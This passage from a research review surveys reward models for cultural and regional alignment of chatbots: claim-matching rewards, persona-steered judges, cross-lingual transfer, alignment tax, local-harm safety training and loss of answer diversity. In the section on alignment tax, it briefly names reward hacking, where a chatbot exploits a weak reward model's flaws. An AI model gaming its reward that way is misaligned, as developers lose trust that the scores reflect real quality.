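The reward in Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *CulFiT*, checks facts instead of opinions. A language model writes a reference answer from collected texts about a culture, and splits both the reference and the chatbot's answer into single claims. Precision, $P$, is the share of the chatbot's claims that match the reference. Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference's claims that the chatbot covered. The reward combines them:

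$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a chatbot makes five claims, three of which match three of the four in the reference, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and the score is 0.67. Feng and colleagues used the score to select pairs for DPO, keeping questions where it was below 0.7 because the chatbot had more to learn from them. Unlike a scalar model's single number, this method shows a developer which claim lowered the score. But it counts a true claim as a mistake if the reference omits it, and it doesn't assess tone.

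Llama3.1-8B's score on the team's benchmark, which uses the same measure, rose from 64.5 to 72.9. Its accuracy on CulturalBench, a multiple-choice test from another team, rose from 66.5% to 73.1%. DPO was the second of two training stages, and either stage alone produced most of the improvement on the team's benchmark, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the reward.

### Telling a reward model whose values to apply

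CRISP gives its models only the culture a scenario is set in. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu et al., 2025) tests how reward models use a detailed description of one person. It combines each of 18 sets of values from World Values Survey respondents with each of 16 sets of style preferences (long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, warm or cold) to create 288 imaginary users. Each profile has about 200 statements about values and four about style.

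The prompts come from PRISM. For each one, GPT-4o wrote two answers that lean towards opposite sides of a survey question, then rewrote them in different styles. The reward model reads a user's profile and has to choose the answer that suits that user. The benchmark contains 165,888 such comparisons, but they all derive from 24 prompts, so the results cover few topics.

Six models took the test: four chatbots acting as judges and two scalar reward models. The best reached about 75% with the full profile. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. The second figure is partly true by construction, because Ghate and colleagues kept only the comparisons that GPT-4.1 judged correctly from the relevant statements. Still, the gap shows that the models could apply a stated preference but often failed to find the right one among 200. (The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer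 ones may search a long profile better.)

Asking for reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 2 to 4 when the profile included values, but did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama3.1-8B. These results give some independent support to the idea behind Think-as-Locals, although the benefit depends on the model.

In some comparisons, one answer agreed with the user's values but was in the wrong style, and the other was in the right style but disagreed with those values. When the instructions didn't say which mattered more, the models chose the answer in the right style about two-thirds of the time. They still favored style when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements about values and four about style, so the length of the values section wasn't the cause.

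They call this a bias towards style over substance. It might be, but that assumes, as the benchmark does, that values should take priority when the profile doesn't specify which matters more. Someone who asked for short answers may well prefer a short reply they disagree with to a long one that shares their opinions. No survey respondent judged any of the answers, so the data can't show whether this is a bias. The finding matters for regional models because a reward model given both a country's values and its manners could end up enforcing mostly the manners.

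Without a profile, all six models leaned towards secular answers, and most preferred long, formal ones. With a profile, they were still 1 to 2 points more accurate for secular users. So the profile has to counteract the models' existing preferences as well as supply information.

One way to shorten a profile is to select norms by theme, as CultureRL does. For Iraq, this matched survey answers better (86.4) than using all 62 norms (82.8). Choosing the five norms most similar to each question did worst (72.3), so a shorter list isn't always better. Another option is to show the reward model examples of a person's choices. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) tested this on moral dilemmas but not on cultural data.

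### Compared with one model per region

None of these experiments compares a norm-based reward model with one trained on local people's choices in the same country. CultureRL comes closest to testing whether regions need separate models, because Zhao, Li and colleagues used the same reward to train nine single-country chatbots and one shared chatbot. The shared chatbot matched survey answers better in every country except Iraq, by about 3 points on average. But it had nine times as much training data, which may explain its lead just as well as anything it learned from comparing countries. The two approaches were about even on Hofstede's questionnaire, and the separate chatbots were better at detecting offensive or biased text in the local language in seven of the nine countries.

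CRISP and CultureRL used far less data than preference training can require. CRISP used an average of about 85 norms and 233 scenarios per culture, and CultureRL used 62 survey answers and 500 questions. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 general preference pairs to remove most of the value gap between two base models. But written sources are also uneven across countries. CRISP has 226 norms for China and 60 for the Netherlands, and a country that no benchmark or survey covers has none.

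Most of the cost moves from paying annotators to running large language models, and CRISP used two of the most capable available. The design of the reward model also affects the cost. Each of CRISP's chatbot training runs needed about 28,000 scores. A scalar model with 0.6 billion parameters can produce these quickly, while a 32-billion-parameter model that writes criteria for every comparison would be much slower. Separate regional models multiply training and maintenance costs by the number of regions, but a shared model has to be retrained for everyone when one country's data changes.

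Norms are also easier to inspect than preference pairs. A panel of local people could read 85 norms in an afternoon and strike out the wrong ones, but nobody could do that with 100,000 pairs. In CultureRL, a correction takes effect at the next training step because the judge reads the list of norms directly. In CRISP, the developer would have to rescore the affected answers and retrain the reward model. Think-as-Locals outputs reasons for each verdict, but a reviewer would have to read them one judgement at a time.

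### Norms that become stereotypes

A short list of norms is easy to read partly because it leaves out disagreement. CultureRL treats the most common answer as the country's norm, whether 95% or 55% of people gave it, and penalises any contradiction. Suppose 70% of a country agrees with each of three norms and the answers are independent. Only 34% of people would agree with all three, so an answer that accurately expressed a random resident's views would earn −1 about two-thirds of the time.

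One of Zhao, Li and colleagues' examples is a question from PRISM about whether someone who has completely cut off their family should still pay for relatives' care or funerals. The chatbot trained for Iraq answers yes, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. The fine-tuned chatbot acknowledges that the user might feel conflicted and lists things to consider. Zhao, Li and colleagues present the first answer as the better one. It matches the majority of Iraqis in the survey, but someone who has cut off their family is unlikely to want the majority's view of family.

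Language models can make norms even more absolute when they write or summarise them. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang had a model turn survey results into norms, which they then used to guide a chatbot without a reward model. From five questions about religion in the United States, the model wrote five statements, one of which mentions diverse spiritual practices and a pluralistic society. It summarised the five by writing that Americans hold core beliefs about God, life after death, Heaven and Hell, which leaves out both the pluralism and the Americans who don't believe in Hell.

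Wang and colleagues also found norms based only on the most common answer worked better than norms based on all the answers in order of popularity. For their largest model, the first kind raised the alignment score from 65.6 to 68.2, and the second only to 65.9. They suggest that the extra information is noise. However, their score counts only the majority's answer as correct, so a chatbot can't score higher by reflecting disagreement within a country.

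CRISP has a similar problem at an earlier stage. Many of its norms come from quiz questions, and for questions about what would be *unusual* in a culture, the model is instructed to write a norm about what to avoid, which turns something few people do into something nobody should do. Yuan and colleagues took some precautions, such as instructing the model that writes the scenarios to avoid stereotypes and overly strong claims, and they warn against using the reward model to make assumptions about individuals. But the main tests measure agreement with the norms, so a chatbot that treated all Germans as alike could still score well.

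A developer could make the reward reflect disagreement among residents by comparing each answer with the survey response of a randomly chosen resident instead of the majority. If a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores -1 on a yes-or-no question, siding with a 55% majority would earn an average of 0.10, and siding with a 95% majority would earn 0.90. Individual profiles like those in EVALUESTEER avoid national averages, but they would require asking users for their views on God, abortion and homosexuality and storing the answers. Ghate and colleagues say that any such system should get explicit permission and let people inspect and delete their profiles.

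## Tests of transfer between languages and countries

A reward model built for one region can fail in another because it processes the local language poorly, lacks local facts and norms, or ranks answers to contested questions as people in the first region would. Papers on cross-lingual and cross-cultural transfer often fail to distinguish these problems, even though a reward model could process Korean perfectly and still apply American preferences to every Korean answer. Most of the evidence so far concerns how well reward models handle different languages.

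### English training data in other languages

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, combined five English datasets into 86,000 synthetic preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained scalar reward models on each version, starting from two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They then translated RewardBench into the same four languages and asked whether English training pairs or pairs in the test language gave better results. The lead of the English-trained models, in percentage points, was:

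| Test language | Reasoning (Llama / Qwen) | Other categories (Llama / Qwen) | Overall (Llama / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +6.9 / +5.4 | +3.5 / +1.8 | +4.3 / +2.6 |
| Italian | +9.4 / +3.2 | +4.9 / +3.1 | +6.0 / +3.2 |
| Korean | +12.9 / +12.2 | +1.4 / +1.7 | +4.3 / +4.3 |
| Chinese | +26.7 / +16.9 | −2.8 / −1.8 | +4.6 / +2.8 |

English-trained models scored higher in all eight overall comparisons, by an average of 4 points. Most of that lead comes from the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code. Without that category, the lead shrinks to 1.5 points (the middle column averages the other three categories), and the Chinese-trained models score higher in Chinese. On ordinary Chinese chat, the English-trained models scored 55% and 59%, against 69% and 70% for the Chinese-trained ones. This exception is serious because chat is where differences in tone are most likely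 to matter.

The comparison is also between original English text and machine translations of it. Translation can introduce errors into a proof or a program. The Chinese-trained Llama model scored 53% on reasoning, barely above guessing, and damaged training data could explain that score better than anything about Chinese. Training on pairs originally written in Chinese might have produced a higher score.

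An English reward model does not work equally well in every language. Hong and colleagues also tested the scalar model ArmoRM, and its accuracy fell from 90% in English to 80% in Spanish and 70% in Chinese, although errors in the translated test may account for some of the drop. English models were still useful for a developer with no local data. When Hong and colleagues used their reward models to label a chatbot's answers for DPO, the English-trained models did at least as well as the local-language ones in all four languages.

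### The case for preserved representations

Hong and colleagues argue that a multilingual language model already represents many languages well, and that reward training in English disturbs those representations least. To measure the disturbance, they ran the same passage through a model in five languages and stacked the five resulting internal states into a matrix. They then computed the share of its largest singular value:

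$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_5}$$

$f$ would be 1 if the five states were identical and 0.2 if they were equally long and at right angles to one another. A rise in $f$ after reward training means the model has lost distinctions it used to make.

English-trained reward models stayed closest to the original value, and Korean-trained ones moved furthest from it. The Llama models moved more than the Qwen models, which is consistent with their larger losses from local-language training. Within the Llama family, however, Korean training caused the largest shift, but English training's lead over local-language training was no larger in Korean than in Spanish.

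The account is plausible, but translation errors could cause both the disturbance and the lower accuracy. To check, one could translate the English pairs into Chinese and back, then train an English model on the result. If that model also did badly, translation errors would be the more likely cause.

The argument also depends on the base model. Hong and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen store words from different languages with similar strength, while two small models trained mainly on English do not. Preserving the internal representations of a model that never learned Korean would presumably do little for Korean users.

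### Whether English is still the best source

Later work supports the claim that preference training transfers between languages, but gives less reason to train only in English. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *mR3*, trained generative reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages and compared them with an earlier English-only series. The results for the versions built on Qwen3-14B were:

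| Training | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench (23 languages) | IndoPref (Indonesian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 88.5% | 73.2% |
| English only | 91.0% | 88.1% | 72.7% |
| 72 languages | 90.8% | 89.2% | 74.1% |

English-only training improved results in English but not in the other languages. The comparison isn't controlled, because the English-only model was trained on just 4,000 examples. It also doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Hong and colleagues compared English with one translated language at a time and didn't test a mixture. Anugraha and colleagues still got their best results when the instructions and the model's reasoning were in English, whatever the language of the answers.

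Other languages can be better sources than English for reasoning, where English had its largest lead in 2024. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) covers reward models that score each step of a solution. The model trained on Russian did best in French, Swahili, Chinese, Telugu and Thai, so similarity between languages did not predict transfer well. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese for two Qwen models, although rewarding the models for reasoning in English generally worked better than rewarding them for using the prompt's language. That study trained language models on tasks with right answers and used no preference data.

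Transfer is weaker for languages with little training text. *Relic* (2025) finds that reward models trained on widely used languages are often unreliable in low-resource Indian languages, and proposes showing the reward model a few relevant examples when it judges responses. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), transfer was difficult even for Korean, Thai and Chinese. Reward models trained on English data from three Reddit forums scored 57% to 68% on translated pairs from the same forums, compared with 51% to 60% for the base model. Current systems may do better, since *CroCo* (2026) finds that newer reward models score higher on M-RewardBench than the original entries.

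### Scoring other languages through an English prompt

A developer can also carry English preferences into other languages without a separate reward model. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after DPO on English pairs. The change that DPO made to the model's probabilities serves as a reward. The method has four steps:

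1. Translate 3,000 English prompts and have the model write ten answers to each in every target language.
2. Score each answer against the *English* version of the prompt, with an added instruction to reply in the target language.
3. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Train on the pairs with DPO, plus a term that makes the preferred answer more probable, then repeat the process.

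With $x_{\text{en}}$ for the English prompt and its added instruction, the score is

$$R(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha|y|$$

The last term penalises length, which models otherwise exploit.

Yang and colleagues checked 100 pairs per language against GPT-4o's choices. Averaged over Spanish, Russian, German and French, scores based on the English prompt agreed with GPT-4o 65% of the time, and scores based on the translated prompt agreed 56% of the time. Translating the answers into English instead gave 47% agreement, no better than guessing. A reward model trained on real multilingual conversations from Arena reached 62%, and its difference from the best method could be due to chance.

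After two rounds, the chatbot's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 13.7% to 26.4% across English and the four other languages. Correcting for length cut the gain from 12.7 points to 6.0. English also improved, so some of the gain in the other languages may be general improvement. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks barely changed. In a separate run with less common languages, the win rate rose from 14% to 30% in Thai but only from 3% to 6% in Swahili.

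Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment to future work, and their method could make it harder. If a Brazilian asks in Portuguese for help with grief, the score for a reply reflects preferences the model learned from English data. The better those preferences transfer, the more uniformly the chatbot will apply them, including in places where people would prefer something else.

A translated benchmark can't detect differences in preference between countries, because it keeps the labels from the original English pairs and no one in the new country judges which answer is better. Suppose most Koreans would reverse the label on 10% of the pairs. A reward model that predicted Korean majorities perfectly would score 90%, while one that copied the English labels would score 100%. For facts and norms, researchers need questions based on local material.

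### Demonstrations from Arab countries

*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues, 2025) used about 3,200 statements on daily life in 13 Arab countries, on topics such as food, weddings and family. Each statement has one culturally correct ending and two wrong ones. The study tunes and prompts language models and doesn't involve reward models. Guo and colleagues didn't use reward models either when they mixed local and foreign pairs. CRISP's success on CultureForest doesn't show whether training data from one culture helps with another.

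Almheiri and colleagues took 12 correct examples from a single country and used them in one of two ways. They either put them in the prompt, or trained on them with DITTO, a variant of DPO that treats the examples as better than the model's own answers. They then tested the model across the region. One test was ordinary multiple choice, and the other checked which ending the model itself found most probable. The average gains, in percentage points, were:

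| Model | Multiple choice, before | Gain with DITTO | Gain with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 34.6% | +22.8 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.7% | +17.6 | +17.7 |
| ALLaM-7B (Arabic-focused) | 69.9% | +0.1 | −14.9 |
| SILMA-9B (Arabic-focused) | 70.8% | +1.1 | +0.5 |

On the probability test, putting examples in the prompt raised scores by 1 to 4 points, while DITTO raised or lowered them by about 1 point or less.

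Almheiri and colleagues conclude that cultural knowledge transfers strongly between Arab countries, but their control experiment suggests a different explanation for the large gains. Twelve examples about the United States raised Qwen's multiple-choice score on Arab culture to 69% when placed in the prompt and 70% when used with DITTO, about the same as the Arab examples did. Indonesian examples worked about as well. Neither set could have taught the model much about Arab culture, so they probably taught it how to answer this type of question. That would also explain why Gemma, which began close to the 33% expected from guessing, had so much room to improve.

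Any benefit specific to Arab examples is small. On the probability test with examples in the prompt, Arab examples beat American ones by 0.7 points for Qwen and 1.2 for ALLaM. With DITTO, American examples did better for both models.

Neither geography nor cultural similarity reliably predicted how much one country's data would improve results for another. For Gemma alone, the correlation between the gain and the distance between capitals ranged from −0.8 to 0.65, depending on the source country and the test. Almheiri and colleagues measured cultural similarity by comparing numerical representations of each country's statements. The average correlations between similarity and multiple-choice gains were between 0.07 and 0.33 for Gemma and Qwen, and slightly negative for the two Arabic-focused models. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in gains.

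The choice of examples may matter more than the choice of country. Lebanese examples on mixed topics raised Gemma's multiple-choice score by 7 points with DITTO, but Lebanese examples about food raised it by 32. Testing several random sets of examples per country would show how much of the apparent difference between countries is due to chance.

### Contested values in another country

A literature search found no experiment that trains a reward model on one country's preferences and tests it on another's, though one may exist. Oh and colleagues came close, with seven national reward models and seven national test sets, but they tested each model only on its own country's set. Testing the other 42 combinations would require no further training.

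Agarwal and colleagues similarly trained a separate chatbot on PLURAL's synthetic pairs for each of five countries and compared each with its own country's profile. They also asked evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values commonly held in their country. The evaluators favoured the PLURAL-trained models over the alternatives. This is encouraging, but Indian evaluators might have rated the Brazilian model just as highly. Having them compare the Indian and Brazilian models directly would show whether the training had captured Indian values or only made the answers sound less American.

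The closest published test uses survey answers. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) trained models to read some of a person's World Values Survey answers and predict the rest. They trained some models on one continent each and tested them on the others. A model trained on people from everywhere matched or beat these single-continent models in every region.

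This favours pooling, but only when the model has a lot of information about the individual. Each person supplied between 50 and 200 answers, and a model can infer from these that someone is religious without being told where they live. An ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the response. People in the survey also often agree with each other. On the simpler version of the questions, always choosing the world's most popular answer was right 65% of the time, compared with 45% for random guessing. A model can therefore seem to transfer well by predicting what most people everywhere believe.

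*Prompts to Proxies* (2025) combines simulated respondents to reproduce a population's survey results. Respondents created for another population reproduced Hong Kong's answers better than those created for Hong Kong. But the errors were larger on questions where Hong Kong and the United States differed, which are the ones that matter for regional fit.

### A train-by-test table of regions

To measure transfer of values, researchers could train a reward model on each region's preferences and test every model in every region. Write $A_{ij}$ for the accuracy of a model trained on region $i$ and tested on region $j$. The cost of using it away from home is

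$$L_{ij} = A_{jj} - A_{ij}$$

This compares two models on the same people's judgements, because the best possible accuracy differs from country to country.

The table also needs the unchanged global model, a model trained on all the regions together, and a general benchmark. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Trained on | Tested in Brazil | Tested in India | General benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
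| Global model, unchanged | 60% | 58% | 85% |
| Brazil | 68% | 65% | 84% |
| India | 66% | 67% | 84% |
| Brazil and India | 68% | 67% | 85% |

Brazilian data raised accuracy in Brazil by 8 points and Indian data raised it by 6, so only 2 points of the gain are specific to Brazil. The pooled model also gains those 2 points. These results would make separate models hard to justify. If the Indian model had scored 52% in Brazil, the case for a separate Brazilian model would be much stronger. The last column shows whether regional training has reduced general competence.

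All the models should start from the same base model and train on the same number of pairs. The test judgements should come from different people than the training data and cover the same prompts and answers in every country. Zhang, Milli and colleagues have most of the data needed for this test. Community Alignment could supply the training pairs for five countries, and their YouGov survey could supply the test judgements. The survey collected about 1,000 judgements per prompt in each country, enough to identify most national majorities, but its 60 prompts cover few subjects.

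The Indian respondents could also help to separate language from country, because half of them read the prompts in English. Testing an American reward model on their choices changes the country but not the language. Testing it on the choices of Hindi readers changes both. (The two Indian groups may differ in education and income, so researchers would have to adjust for that.)

Local facts and norms need their own columns, which could use the everyday-knowledge questions in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' CARB. The values columns should report separately on pairs where national majorities differ. If the majorities in two countries differ on 10% of pairs, and each country splits 60% to 40% on those pairs, a perfect model of the wrong country's majority would lose 20 points on the disputed pairs but only 2 points overall. A 2-point loss would probably go undetected in a test set the size of Mexico's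 in PRISM, which has 122 pairs and a standard error of more than 4 points.

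## Tests of what regional tuning costs in general ability and diversity

A train-by-test table needs a general benchmark because regional training can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the region. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, and it can occur in the reward model or in the chatbot trained with it. Either model can lose ability without the other doing so. For example, a reward model that has lost its ability to judge mathematics does little damage to the chatbot if every training prompt is about etiquette.

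Most studies test only the chatbot. Think-as-Locals also tested its reward models, which gained 3 to 4 points on M-RewardBench and more on CARB. Oh and colleagues tested reward models directly too, though not on mathematics or code. The variant that did best on their disagreement set did worst overall.

### How a loss can arise

The simplest cause of lost general ability is overwriting. A language model uses the same weights for Brazilian etiquette and long division, and many passes over a few thousand regional judgements can change those weights a lot. A loss computed only on regional pairs doesn't measure any resulting fall in arithmetic ability. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) describes this as a risk of tuning on cultural data alone.

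Labels can also reward style over correctness. An annotator who can't check a calculation may choose the longer or friendlier answer, and training then favours length or friendliness. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, show how length enters the DPO loss. Let $q_c$ and $q_r$ be the average change per token in the log-probability of the chosen and the rejected answer, and $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ their lengths in tokens. The margin that DPO tries to increase is

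$$m = \bar q\,(\ell_c-\ell_r) + \bar\ell\,(q_c-q_r)$$

where $\bar q$ and $\bar\ell$ are the averages over the two answers. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The margin is 2, although the model has learned nothing about why one answer is better.

The third cause is reward hacking, in which a chatbot exploits the flaws of a weak reward model. The experiments below don't test this, because none of them trains a chatbot against a separate reward model. The closest evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, whose chatbot's score on CultureForest fell sharply when they trained it with a general reward model, but the reason is unclear.

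### Which tests reveal a loss

Kim and colleagues define a model's general capability as its average score on $K$ benchmarks, and forgetting as the fall in that average from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the trained model $\pi_\theta$:

$$C(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi), \qquad F(\pi_\theta) = C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta)$$

A positive $F$ means that the model got worse. They trained two chatbots with DPO on about 44,000 English pairs about helpfulness from HH-RLHF, and updated all the weights. These pairs have nothing to do with any region, but the results show where preference training does its damage:

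| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 → 66.2 | 73.5 → 73.0 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 83.6 → 81.6 | 89.5 → 89.5 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 80.6 → 70.7 | 76.4 → 70.4 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.9 → 76.3 | 84.1 → 83.9 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 66.5 → 62.8 | 84.1 → 79.3 |
| Average | 76.9 → 71.5 | 81.5 → 79.2 |

Forgetting was 5.35 points for Llama and 2.31 for Qwen. Scores on the two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science changed little, while instruction following fell by 6 to 10 points, so a study that tests only knowledge could miss most of the loss. The coding test has 164 problems, so its two drops, of six and eight problems, could be partly chance.

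The two studies with the most reassuring results on cultural tuning have this weakness. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Mining*, searched Wikipedia for topics that have no close counterpart in other languages, such as the Chinese idea of *jianghu*, a socio-moral order in ancient China. A large Qwen model wrote 50,000 questions and answers about such topics, and the team fine-tuned two smaller chatbots on them. There were no preference pairs. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on cultural questions and then used DPO on pairs that they selected with their claim-matching reward. The general scores before and after were:

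| Method and model | General test | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| C-Mining, Qwen2.5-7B | Global-MMLU-Lite | 54.28 → 54.56 |
| C-Mining, Qwen3-32B | Global-MMLU-Lite | 69.27 → 69.61 |
| CulFiT, Llama3.1-8B | CSQA | 70.1 → 73.1 |
| | HellaSwag | 71.5 → 72.7 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 36.8 → 38.7 |
| CulFiT, Qwen2.5-7B | CSQA | 80.3 → 80.6 |
| | HellaSwag | 75.9 → 77.5 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 47.0 → 47.1 |

All eight scores rose slightly. C-Mining's cultural gains were larger, at 6.0 and 2.4 points on the hard version of CulturalBench, so the tuning changed the models. But Global-MMLU-Lite covers subjects from science to the humanities, and its average could rise even if science scores fell.

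Zeng and colleagues also ran their procedure on randomly chosen Wikipedia topics. Training on the resulting data lowered the larger model's score by 1.3 points on CulturalBench and 1.5 on BLEnD, though it raised two other cultural scores. Poorly chosen cultural data can evidently reduce some cultural ability. The paper doesn't report a general score for this version, which would have shown whether the stable result above came from good data or just from gentle training.

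Feng and colleagues conclude that cultural training improves general reasoning, but they had no comparison model trained on the same amount of non-cultural text. Their benchmarks, CSQA and HellaSwag, test common sense about everyday situations, which is fairly close to what the training data cover. They report general scores only after both training stages, so DPO could have undone part of an earlier gain. Scores on 150 translated MMLU questions also rose from 52.0 to 62.5, but these questions cover subjects such as world religions and sociology and don't test general competence. Neither study tested code, mathematical word problems or instruction following.

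*The Culture Funnel* reports almost no gain from cultural fine-tuning, even on cultural benchmarks. The fine-tuning used about 475,000 examples, the 15% of a large training mixture that had some cultural content. Across five benchmarks (three cultural, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge), changes ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a fall of 5.0.

### Training against local and global harms

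An older study, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), shows how much a judgement of general ability can depend on the measure. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model from Cohere to avoid two kinds of harm. People everywhere would recognise a global harm, such as a request for help building a bomb, while recognising a local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge. For example, one Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group whom the country's education system has left out, shouldn't be educated.

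Native speakers wrote about 7,400 such prompts in eight languages. For training, a language model rewrote a small sample of them into thousands of new ones, two models answered, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. The main training set combined about 5,500 of these safety pairs with 30,000 general pairs, so 15% of it concerned safety. The results, averaged over six languages, were:

| Training | Harmful answers | Win rate against original model | Translation from English | Translation into English |
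|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | – | 32.3 | 37.8 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 13.6% | 67.4% | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 14.2% | 71.0% | 25.7 | 29.5 |
| DPO alone | 22.4% | 48.0% | 31.5 | 33.7 |

The abstract reports "minimal degradation in general performance". The win rates are consistent with that, but the translation scores, which measure overlap with reference translations, fell by about a fifth in the version the paper recommends. Translation scores were lowest for the model with the highest win rate and highest for the model with the lowest. GPT-4 judged the outputs used to calculate the win rates and had also labelled the training pairs, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the model learning to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

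Aakanksha and colleagues attribute the fall in translation scores to the lack of translation examples in the training data, which seems likely. The safety pairs may therefore not have caused the fall, since they made up a small part of the mixture, and the paper gives no translation scores for the other mixtures.

The team then trained on one kind of harm at a time. Before training, about 26% of answers to local prompts and 36% of answers to global ones were harmful. With fine-tuning followed by DPO, the rates became:

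| Safety pairs used | Local prompts | Global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on either local or global examples reduced harms of the other kind by more than half, and local examples worked better against global harms than global examples did. Training on both kinds did worse than training on local examples alone. The reason is unclear, and Aakanksha and colleagues don't explain it. Variation between training runs may account for part of the difference, since the three training sets gave much closer results with fine-tuning alone (between 10.5% and 12.7%). The absolute rates of harm are probably too low, because native speakers who checked a sample judged 30.5% of the DPO-trained model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 judged 14.4% harmful.

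The result is encouraging for safety, because declining an abusive request takes much the same skill across regions. It is weaker evidence about contested values, since a good answer in one place may be a poor one in another. Even for safety, the transfer had gaps, as local harms increased in French although harm fell overall.

### Answers that become more alike

A model can keep its general ability while its answers become less varied. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) had six open chatbots with 4 to 9 billion parameters answer 31 World Values Survey questions as particular people. Each prompt gave the person's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The researchers then fine-tuned the chatbots on survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries and tested them on answers from 80 people per country.

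They score the similarity of two answers $y_i$ and $y_j$ on an ordered scale with $n$ options as

$$S(y_i,y_j) = 1 - \frac{|y_i-y_j|}{n-1}$$

For unordered options, $S$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Alignment is the average similarity between a chatbot's answer and the real person's answer, where the chatbot is playing that person. Diversity is the average of $1-S$ over the chatbot's answers for people in different countries. Both are reported on a scale from 0 to 100.

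Alignment rose in every model, by between 1.7 points (Gemma) and 11.9 (Mistral). The other measures changed as follows:

| Model | Diversity | Answers matching the most common human choice | Different options used per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 41% → 48% | 2.48 → 1.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 41% → 58% | 2.06 → 1.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 42% → 57% | 2.31 → 1.65 |
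| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 41% → 56% | 2.66 → 1.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 39% → 52% | 2.39 → 1.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40% → 55% | 2.64 → 1.19 |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | 50% | 3.61 |

After tuning, Qwen2.5 gave nearly everyone in all 14 countries the same answer to a given question, and its alignment score went up.

Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose 60% of people in every country answer yes to a question, and nothing in the role descriptions reveals who says no. A chatbot that always answers yes matches 60% of people and has a diversity of 0. A chatbot that answers yes for a random 60% of roles has a diversity of 48, the same as the real population, but matches only 52% of people, so the first chatbot gets the higher alignment score. Training a model to predict individual answers also pushes it toward always answering yes.

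The evaluation also took only each chatbot's most probable answer, so a model that had learned the 60:40 split perfectly would still answer yes every time. Zhang, Xu and Zhang could check for this by comparing the probabilities the models give each option with the survey percentages. If the two match, the models still contain the minority views, and a developer could recover them by sampling.

Some results are worse than this explanation can account for. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang, Xu and Zhang suggest that this option is a safe middle choice because it is close to several common answers. But when more than half of people choose one option on an ordered scale, no other option can have a higher average similarity, so "trust somewhat"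 was the safer choice. Similarly, a version of Qwen3 trained without American and Australian data most often gave an answer about religious attendance that only 6% of people had chosen.

Results for a low-scoring group of Nigerians show the risk to minorities, though less consistently than the paper claims. The paper states that tuning worsened the match with this group in all the model families. In its results, however, three of the six models matched the group better after training on all 14 countries, while Qwen2.5 fell from 51.5 to 37.6. All six got worse when the researchers left out the United States and Australia, which is surprising because this increased Nigeria's share of the data.

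The proposed cause is that neural networks tend to settle on solutions that use few independent directions in their internal space. This would leave fine-tuning little room to work in, so it would keep the most common pattern and lose finer distinctions. As evidence, Zhang, Xu and Zhang recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question, before and after tuning. In most settings, fewer than 10% of the neurons listed before tuning were still listed afterwards, and the tuned models used fewer different neurons in total.

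The narrowing could just as well be an effect of the model giving everybody the same answer, which takes fewer neurons. Tuning the same models on an unrelated task would show whether the shift has anything to do with culture. The researchers offer their account as an interpretation, not a causal proof.
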